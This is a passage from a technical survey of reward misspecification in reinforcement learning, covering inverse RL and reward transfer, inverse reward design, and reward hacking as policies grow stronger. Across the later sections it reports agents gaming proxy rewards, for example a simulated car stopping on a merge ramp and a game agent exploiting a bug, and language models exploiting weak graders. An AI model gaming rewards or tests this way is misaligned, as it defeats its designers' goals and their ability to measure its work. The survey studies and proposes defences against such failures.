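If the designer saved the last column of the first table as rewards for each action in each state, the agent still receives 1.8 for going right, even though that move now leads to the worthless room. Nothing offsets this reward, because the penalty of 2 applies only when the agent leaves R. Recomputing the shaping from the states the agent visits avoids the error, because the theorem holds for any dynamics.

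Hand-written shaping usually takes the safer form, because a designer who rewards progress towards a goal measures the agent's position at every step. The stored form is more likely when a program learns the reward from data as a function of state and action. Such a function does not separate the goal from the shaping.

### Rewards learned from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a set of demonstrations, usually recordings of an expert doing the task, and infers a reward under which that behaviour would be best. One attraction is that the reward might still be useful in a new environment where copying the expert's movements would fail. But the demonstrations don't determine a unique reward, because the shaping theorem implies that if a reward explains them, so does the same reward with any potential-based shaping added.

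Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two. Their method, known as AIRL, trains a classifier and a policy in turn. The classifier receives single steps, some from the expert and some from the current policy, and estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. It calculates this from a learned score f and the probability π with which the current policy takes that action:

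D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

The policy then trains on a reward that rises with D, and the cycle repeats until the policy's steps look just like the expert's. Then D is 1/2 everywhere, so exp(f) = π, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert would take the action. Using f as the reward therefore only rewards the agent for doing what the expert did in the old environment, much like the stored list in the tiny maze.

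Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two learned functions:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping and can absorb any shaping that the demonstrations suggest. The function g depends only on the state. After training, the researchers discard h and use g as the reward in the new environment. In the tiny maze, g would be high in room R, and an agent trained on it would take whichever action led there.

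"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests whether a learned reward still works in a changed environment, using a small maze where the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on actions pushed the agent along its old route, which the wall now blocked.

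A harder test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. With this policy, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown.

| Method | Average score of the disabled Ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
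| Training on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Training on a state-only reward from an earlier method | −43.4 |
| Reusing a policy copied from the expert | −58.8 |

The copied policy had been close to optimal on the intact robot, so its failure is policy overfitting. The policy trained on the AIRL reward produced a useful gait but scored only about 41% as much as the policy trained on the true reward. The same algorithm trained both policies, so the learned reward probably accounts for most of the difference.

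### When a state-only reward is enough

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in training, and the training dynamics are "decomposable". They also prove that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

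Requiring the reward to depend only on states excludes many ordinary rewards, such as a penalty for using fuel or turning the wheel sharply. It can also lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the restriction too strict. They let the reward depend on a compressed description of the state and action, and train the compression to keep as little information as possible about the next state, so that the classifier has little from which to build shaping tied to the old dynamics. They also average over classifiers from earlier in training, because the final one has specialised in distinguishing a nearly perfect policy from the expert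 and may give misleading rewards to a policy early in training. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, the resulting rewards matched the true ones more closely than those from earlier methods and led to higher scores.

Decomposability is a less obvious condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked to each other.

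A chessboard on which the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step fails this condition, because every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the learned reward contains an extra 0.9 on every white square and −1 on every black one. Each white square followed by a black one then adds 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The extra reward does not change the best route, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. In a new environment where the agent may stand still, it can wait on a white square and collect the extra 0.9 at every step. Allowing the expert to stand still during training would have prevented this, and Fu and colleagues suggest such an option as one way to meet the condition.

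Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to check. They propose a condition on the matrix P, which lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. If |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix, the learned reward should transfer, for γ close to 1, when

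rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

They show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from the training algorithms. They recommend using PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train on it in the new environment.

The rank condition appears to be too weak, however. The chessboard meets it as long as the expert can get from any square to any other, yet when γ is close to 1 the misleading extra reward is still possible there, at almost +1 on white squares and almost −1 on black. The condition ensures that only a constant potential adds nothing to the reward, but it doesn't exclude a potential that adds a different amount on each colour. Random matrices are also an odd model of a maze, since they let the agent jump from any square to almost any other, although Zhang and colleagues extend their analysis to a limited number of obstacles. Their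 advice on algorithms may still be sound, as it doesn't depend on the rank condition.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential produces shaping that differs between actions in at least one state. On the chessboard, a potential that depends only on colour produces the same shaping for every action, so the condition fails and demonstrations do not determine the reward. Rewards that also depend on actions remain ambiguous up to shaping, however many demonstrations there are.

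### Why one environment guarantees so little

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that inferred rewards are not guaranteed to transfer to a changed environment when rewards can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current one, as many do. The proof covers the three standard models of an expert: one who always acts optimally, one who chooses better actions more often, and one who balances reward against randomness. If the dynamics change in even one state, then for any expert behaviour in the old environment, there are two rewards that fit it equally well but differ as much as two rewards can in the new one. Their measure of difference tracks how much an agent could lose by maximising one reward when the other is correct.

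They illustrate this with a slippery floor. An agent that chooses "right" moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3, and the other directions work in the same way. These invented numbers fit their example:

| Movement that results | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
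| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right earns an average of 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Choosing left earns −1 under both, and choosing up or down earns 0, so an expert would behave identically under either reward. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, A rewards the agent for going right and B for going left.

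Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the original tiny maze, if room L has a potential of 100 and all other rooms have 0, the agent receives 90 for entering L and −100 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 these rewards cancel, because the −100 is discounted to −90. With the same rewards at γ = 0.89, going left returns 90 − 89 = 1, slightly more than the 0.89 for going right, so the agent chooses the worthless room.

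In these examples, the smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the misleading reward has to be. If the training floor caused a slip on only one step in a hundred, reward B would need 199 for a diagonal move to make up for −1 on a straight one. A method that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to produce such a number. The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee transfer, but it does not establish how often transfer fails in practice. When a learned reward does transfer, it is partly because of assumptions that the designer added, such as AIRL's restriction to rewards that depend only on the state.

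### Demonstrations from several environments

More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. An expert who goes right in the tiny maze and left after the swap rules out the stored list of rewards, since under that list going right has the higher return in both mazes. Earlier theoretical work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the environments when each demonstration is hard to obtain.

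Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment that should add the most information. An environment adds a lot if a small change in a still uncertain part of the reward would noticeably change what the expert does there.

One experiment used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and randomly placed walls. The mazes in a set shared a starting square and three goals, whose values the program had to infer. When the program chose the mazes from the start, its worst-case loss after 20 demonstrations was as low as after 100 demonstrations from cycling through the mazes. With the initial cycling phase, the method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares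 all have the same value.

The researchers also tested learned rewards in 1,000 new environments with 20 states each. The figures below are worst-case losses, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten training environments.

| Method | Worst-case loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Reward learned from chosen environments, without initial cycling | 12.6 |
| Reward learned by cycling through all ten | 19.6 |
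| Policy copied from one environment | 20.0 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 24.4 |

The reward learned from a single environment did worse here than a copied policy, even though transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. Even the best method left a considerable loss. Villin and colleagues show that part of this loss comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments cannot remove that part.

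The experiments used small environments and a simulated expert whose degree of randomness was given to the program. The behavior of a human driver or robot operator would be harder to interpret. The method also has to compute a best policy for every environment it uses, which would take a lot of computation for robots.

### Terrain the designer never met

Hand-written rewards have the same gap. A designer who tests a reward only in environments without lava cannot tell whether it handles lava correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and the robot may drive into it.

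Their method, inverse reward design, takes the formula Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, given the environment she had in mind. It describes each possible reward by a set of weights w on features such as the number of grass squares on a route. A robot that maximises her written reward w̃ in the training environment would collect certain average feature totals there, φ̃. The likelihood assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that work well in training:

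P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w* stands for the weights she really has in mind, and w*·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour is by her own standards. A larger β means that she is a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible intention after seeing her formula:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior, the probability of w* before seeing the formula. Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so the posterior accounts for the alternatives she did not choose.

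For example, suppose Alice could choose between only two rewards, one that keeps the robot off the grass in training and one that sends it over five squares of grass, and she chooses the first. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993 if a grass square is worth −1 to her, and 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.007 if it is worth +1. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that she dislikes grass is 99.3%. The posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, because there is no lava in training and her choice is equally likely whether she hates lava or loves it.

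In realistic problems, Z is hard to compute because each alternative reward requires solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a random sample of alternatives or proceed as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour that her reward produces in training. The second approximation turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with β as the number of demonstrations.

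The robot still has to decide whether to cross the lava. Suppose three reward weights for lava are equally likely and each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the detour takes eight.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that the lava's weight was 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their trials, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. They also had to choose a reference point, since adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case. The average features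 from the training environment worked best as the reference point.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a gridworld with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot sometimes headed for the lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

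In two harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a lava feature. The method still worked well when the written reward was a simple formula in these measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label some lava squares as targets before the robot planned its route.

Lavaland does not measure what a robot loses by being cautious, because its new terrain is always harmful. If the unknown squares in the table held gold worth 10 each, the robot would take the same detour and score −8 instead of 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and one version of their planner keeps the robot where it is when its uncertainty is very high. A robot that often meets new things might therefore get little done.

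The method also assumes that human mistakes are independent and random, whereas most of the Hungry Thirsty experts made the same kind of mistake. If Alice's reward is already wrong in training for a systematic reason, the posterior can assign high probability to a wrong reward.

### Searching for environments that expose a bad reward

Asking Alice about lava would often be better than avoiding everything new. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of posterior to decide which environments to show a designer during development. The method looks for informative cases in advance, whereas a designer working alone writes a reward, tests it, and revises it after eventually coming across a case where it fails.

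A program keeps a set of possible rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It draws candidate environments from a simulator and estimates how much the designer's response to each one would reduce the uncertainty:

information gain = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after the response

The designer then sees the most informative environment and writes a reward that works either in that environment alone or in all the environments so far. In Alice's case, another plain lawn would have almost no information value because every remaining reward leads to the same route there, while a lawn with lava would have a lot because the three possible lava weights lead to different routes. The current reward often fails in environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behavior, so the method can find failures without searching for them directly.

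He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. In tests with simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the proposed environments led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

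They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the track and stopping. Rewards designed with the method's proposals led to the fewest violations. The experts also disliked some driving that broke none of the rules, such as narrowly missing another car. A search for rule violations alone would not have found these cases. The sample is small, but the result supports testing a reward in situations where plausible intentions call for different behaviour, much as Villin and colleagues later did with demonstrations.

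The search needs a lot of computing because each round requires planning a route for every possible reward in every candidate environment. The simulated car had known dynamics and a fast planner. In a task that needs reinforcement learning, each plan would require a separate training run, which He and Dragan consider impractical without further work.

The designer also has to spend time on every proposed case, but only before deployment. A cautious robot is held back by its uncertainty whenever it meets something new. The search cannot entirely replace caution, because it can only propose environments that the simulator can generate. If nobody has put lava in the simulator, Alice will never have to decide what reward to assign it, and the robot will first meet it after deployment.

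## Traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators: the same reward with a stronger or retrained policy

A reward can also fail when the learner changes but the environment does not. A team may switch to a larger neural network, train for longer, add better sensors, or retrain the policy from scratch. A stronger policy can find high-scoring behaviour that the old one never reached. A policy retrained from scratch starts out unskilled, and a reward that suited a skilled policy may guide it poorly.

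### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the strength of a policy affects reward hacking. They used four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers.
- In the pandemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of social distancing each day.
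- In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

For each simulator, the researchers wrote a "true" reward as the task metric and one or more deliberately faulty proxies. They trained policies on a proxy alone, then scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others substituted a different measure meant to capture the same thing, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

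| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
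| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the networks, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. With five of the nine proxy rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size and the behaviour visibly changed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

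Three of the four proxies with wrong weights did no harm, which suggests that some reward errors remain harmless even when the policy is strong. Wrong weights matter only if they reverse the order of two policies that the agent could learn. If one way of driving is both faster and smoother than the others, it stays the best whatever the weights are. But the Riverraid result is less reassuring than the table suggests. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement, and the agent's true reward rose and then fell.

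The researchers chose these nine proxies by hand, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

### One car held on the ramp

The clearest case is a motorway merge, where a self-driving car on a ramp must join a stream of human drivers. The true reward is based on average commuting time and the proxy on average speed, which seem like the same goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a version of this benchmark in which the proxy weights speed, acceleration and the gap between cars at 1, 1 and 0.1, and the true reward uses the same weights but replaces speed with commuting time.

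Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks learned to stop on the ramp. An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, and each has to travel 1 km. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 24 m/s. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 m/s, and it waits for the whole five minutes of the simulation.

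| Behaviour | Average speed | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 24 m/s | 42 s |
| The car waits on the ramp | (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 m/s | (20 × 33 + 300) / 21 ≈ 46 s |

The proxy reward is therefore higher when the ramp is blocked, although the average journey takes longer and one passenger never arrives. The small networks looked safe only because they did not learn to block the ramp.

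The fault also depends on how busy the road is. With three cars on the motorway instead of 20, and the same speeds, blocking the ramp would give an average speed of 22.5 m/s, so merging would score higher on the proxy. With four cars, the two behaviours would score the same. A designer who tested this proxy in light traffic would see nothing wrong with it, even with a large policy network.

### Stronger policies in the other simulators

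The pandemic proxy counts infections and the severity of restrictions but omits the political cost of imposing them. Larger networks learned to impose strict rules earlier than smaller ones did. This scored well because it kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward penalises strict rules imposed when the public can see little sign of illness. The omission was substantial, since Liu and colleagues give political cost a weight of 10, the same as infections. Some public health officials might still prefer the larger networks' policy, but it counts as a failure because the researchers decided that political cost matters.

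The same happened in the glucose simulator, where the proxy measures the risk to the patient's health and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so a policy has to prevent one visit for every 4,200 or so extra units to break even. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, which is bad for patients who cannot afford the insulin, though patients who can afford it benefit from the lower risk.

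In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Both rewards rose with larger networks, which flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. This happened even though the proxy discouraged shooting enemies, which also earns points. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

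Network size is only a rough measure of a policy's strength, so Pan and colleagues also rounded the cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps in the traffic simulator and changed how many people were tested at random in the pandemic simulator. The amount of testing determines how much the policy knows about infections. Finer control lowered the true reward in traffic, and more testing lowered it slightly in the pandemic. The proxy reward changed little in either case, so the better-equipped policies were not clearly better at maximising it. They settled on different behaviour that scored worse on the true reward.

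A clearly positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward is not enough to rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once when less than 1% of training was complete and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation fell during training but mostly stayed high, and hacking still occurred. Only the speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation. The reward pairs with the highest correlations did not lead to hacking, so checking the correlation has some value as a safeguard.

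Stronger models do not always hack their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger code-writing language models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models of three sizes exploited a weak grader at similar rates.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In several of these experiments, training on the proxy helped at first and did harm later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

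They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is then each frequency multiplied by the matching reward and added up:

J = η · R

Each possible policy is a point in a space of such lists, and each reward is a direction in that space. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a side of the region. The policy can then move only along that side, and moving along it to increase the proxy further may lower the true reward.

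For example, suppose a car meets green and amber lights equally often, whatever it does. Let x be the share of green lights at which it drives on, and y the share of amber lights. The proxy reward, which measures progress, is 3x + y. The true reward is 3x − y, because driving through an amber light is dangerous. An untrained policy drives on half the time at both. Driving on at green adds three times as much to the proxy reward as driving on at amber, so x rises three times as fast as y during training.

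| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| The car always drives on at green | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Early in training, the gain at green lights outweighs the harm at amber ones. Once the car always drives on at green, it can raise the proxy further only by running more amber lights, so the true reward falls. The proxy rewarded running amber lights from the start, but the gains at green lights hid this error at first.

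Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, including gridworlds and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. They trained policies with increasing optimisation pressure, meaning a stronger preference for the best action over a random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. Proxies at a smaller angle to the true reward caused fewer drops. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the random rewards, which is not how people write rewards in practice.

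The geometry explains gradual decline better than the sudden changes at the merge because it assumes a fixed set of possible policies, whereas a larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot. Other theories propose different causes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, raising the proxy does little damage. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the highest proxy scores coincide with worse outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy with limited information about the true reward can be useful for an agent of limited ability but disastrous for a sufficiently capable one.

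### Stopping early

If the true reward rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. The difficulty is that the designer usually can't see the true reward during training. Karwowski and colleagues show that an upper limit on the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is enough. Their rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < sin θ × |R|

Here |R| is the length of the proxy's direction vector. The left side is the rate at which the proxy improves, which falls each time the policy reaches another side of the region. When the rate is too low, further training would reduce some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy.

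In the traffic light example, the angle θ is about 37°, so sin θ is 0.6. The proxy's direction has length √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so the threshold is 0.6 × 3.16 ≈ 1.9. The proxy improves at a rate of 3.16 until the car has learned to drive on at every green light, and then at a rate of 1. That second rate is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at that point, with a true reward of 2.33.

The rule removed the drop in every experiment. But it is cautious because it must protect against every true reward within the angle. If driving on at amber were slightly good, and the true reward were 3x + 0.5y, stopping would give 3.33 and full training 3.5. On average the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when four in five experiments had no drop to prevent. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates θ, and the occupancy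 measure takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

### Keeping a stronger policy near a trusted one

An old policy can serve as a standard for judging its replacement. Pan and colleagues tested whether this comparison could reveal a bad policy without access to the true reward. They gave a detector one trusted policy of moderate quality, usually from a small network, and 10 to 23 other policies to check. For the states each of these policies visited, the detector compared the policy's actions with those the trusted policy would take, and flagged large differences.

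A detector that guesses would score 50%, and one that rates every bad policy as more unusual than every good one would score 100%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task, and all the detectors that Pan and colleagues report scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Part of the reason for the low scores is probably that a much better policy also acts differently from a mediocre one. A later tool, *SimHack* (2026), instead predicts before training when hacking will begin, and its predictions carried over to different model sizes and learning rates.

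Another option is to restrict the new policy during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) subtracts a penalty when the policy visits different states, or acts differently in them, from a reference policy. This improved the true reward in all the benchmark environments tested. Liu and colleagues go further and train the policy against the worst true reward that is still plausible. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r in the situations the reference policy visits. The improvement in true reward over the reference policy is then at least

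r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The true reward is measured the same way. χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the reference policy's.

If r = 0.7, a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1.5 is guaranteed an improvement of 0.7 − 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.2. A policy with P = 2 and χ² = 12 scores twice as high on the proxy, but its guarantee is 1.4 − 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ −0.6. The second policy may still be excellent, but the earlier evidence that the proxy was sound doesn't cover most of what the policy now does.

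In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, policies trained this way did better in the worst case than policies trained with the simpler penalty, and about as well on the true reward. Someone still has to choose r, and the right value for a new task can't be known in advance. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose.

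### A fresh agent on a learned reward

The rewards so far were written by hand as formulas. Many systems instead learn a reward from people's preferences. With a learned reward, a new agent can fail even if it is no stronger than the old one.

A common method repeats four steps. The current policy acts, a person compares pairs of short recordings, a network adjusts its reward to fit the answers, and the policy trains on the adjusted reward. The method assumes that if two recordings have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the person prefers the first with probability

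e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Reward learning produces a trained policy and a reward network, and researchers mostly judge the result by the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests the reward network instead, by freezing it, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring how well that policy does on the true reward.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the person. Each run of reward learning had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons in total. The researchers varied the original policy's training budget, up to a total of eight million steps. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward, which gave 50 new policies per budget. The new policies used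 the same algorithm and settings as the original ones.

With a larger budget, the original policies did better and the new policies did worse. Someone who judged the rewards only by the original policies would have chosen the one that worked worst for the new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons are the cause. With a budget of one million steps, the policy trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, and with eight million it trains for 160,000. The policy with the larger budget soon runs well, so nearly all its comparisons are between two good recordings. The smaller budget gives comparisons across the whole range, from stumbling to running. The reward network with the larger budget may therefore learn to tell good running from very good running, but learn little about how to get from lying on the floor, where a new policy starts, to taking a first step.

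The recorded comparisons fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it, for example by adding comparisons of bad running. Another possible cause is that the original policy learned from a reward that changed in every round, while the new one gets only the final version. Luo and colleagues had a similar concern about the final classifier when they inferred rewards from demonstrations.

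This resembles the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues measured, but it does not quite fit their definition because the algorithm, the hyperparameters and the environment all stayed the same. The reward had become fitted to one policy's history.

The trend did not appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where new policies did slightly better than the originals. In a larger gridworld, with two rooms and a reward for staying in one of them, some new policies failed for a different reason. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward network had little data about it and sometimes assigned a very high reward to a square there, which a new policy could then head for. Averaging the rewards of five separately trained networks fixed this, because the networks rarely made the same mistake in the same place. Every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original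 policies did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the problem.

### Repairing a reward, then retraining on it

Designers who find a fault in an old reward can edit it by hand or learn a new one from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose something in between. They keep the written proxy and learn a correction g, which is added to it:

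repaired reward = proxy + g

In each round, a policy trains on the current version of the reward. The method then collects preferences between this policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and fits the correction g to all the preferences so far. In the merge example, a person would prefer the run in which the car merges, although its average speed is 24 m/s, compared with 28.6 m/s in the run with the blocked ramp. The correction can make up the difference by adding at least 4.6 to the first run or subtracting it from the second. The method favours subtracting, on the theory that most faulty rewards overvalue something bad. It also keeps the correction small wherever the proxy already agrees with the person. A penalty for cars that stand still on the ramp could be enough, and the rest of the formula would stay the same.

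Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a small gridworld. The repaired rewards produced policies at least as good as those trained on rewards learned from scratch, and usually required fewer preferences. The method worked about as well even when the reference policy took random actions. However, it needed a somewhat reasonable proxy reward, and failed when the starting reward was a random network.

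The preferences came from the true reward, with some random error. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and 6,241 for the pandemic, which is more than real experts could realistically judge. Each pandemic comparison was between two complete runs of 192 steps.

They also repeated McKinney and colleagues' test by training new policies on the repaired rewards with new random seeds. These policies did nearly as well as possible in all three simulators. When the researchers continued training past the number of steps used during the repair, the results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator.

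In this glucose task, the proxy reward is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health. Pan and colleagues' table lists a task with these roles reversed, where health is the proxy and cost is the true reward. Before adopting either formula, a hospital would have to ask whose goal it represents.

The declining glucose result and the HalfCheetah result probably have the same cause. People or a program compared only the behaviour that policies showed while the reward was being learned. In HalfCheetah, the comparisons left out the clumsy early behaviour that a new policy has to pass through. In the glucose simulator, they may have left out what a policy does after unusually long training.

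### Reusing an old reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible if the algorithm stays the same, but the number of steps is a poor guide to how far a policy will get with a different algorithm. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) used a language model to improve policies in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, with Pan and colleagues' settings. This method needed far fewer steps than PPO in all three, and in traffic and glucose it reached much higher returns than PPO did within the same budget. A team that replaced PPO with this method and kept the old step count could push the reward well beyond the point at which anyone had checked it.

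It is safer to save the policy at regular intervals and score each version on the task metric, even if each measurement takes a lot of resources. A few measurements would show whether the metric has begun to fall while the reward still rises. The measurements need to continue throughout training, because the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found give little warning, and a smooth curve up to one network size does not show how a policy of the next size will behave.

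The old policy's performance is poor evidence that a learned reward will produce another good policy. The direct test is to train several new policies from scratch, with different seeds, before relying on the reward or deleting the old policy. If the new policies fail and the old one still works, the team can keep using the old one while collecting comparisons of the behaviour that the reward scores incorrectly.

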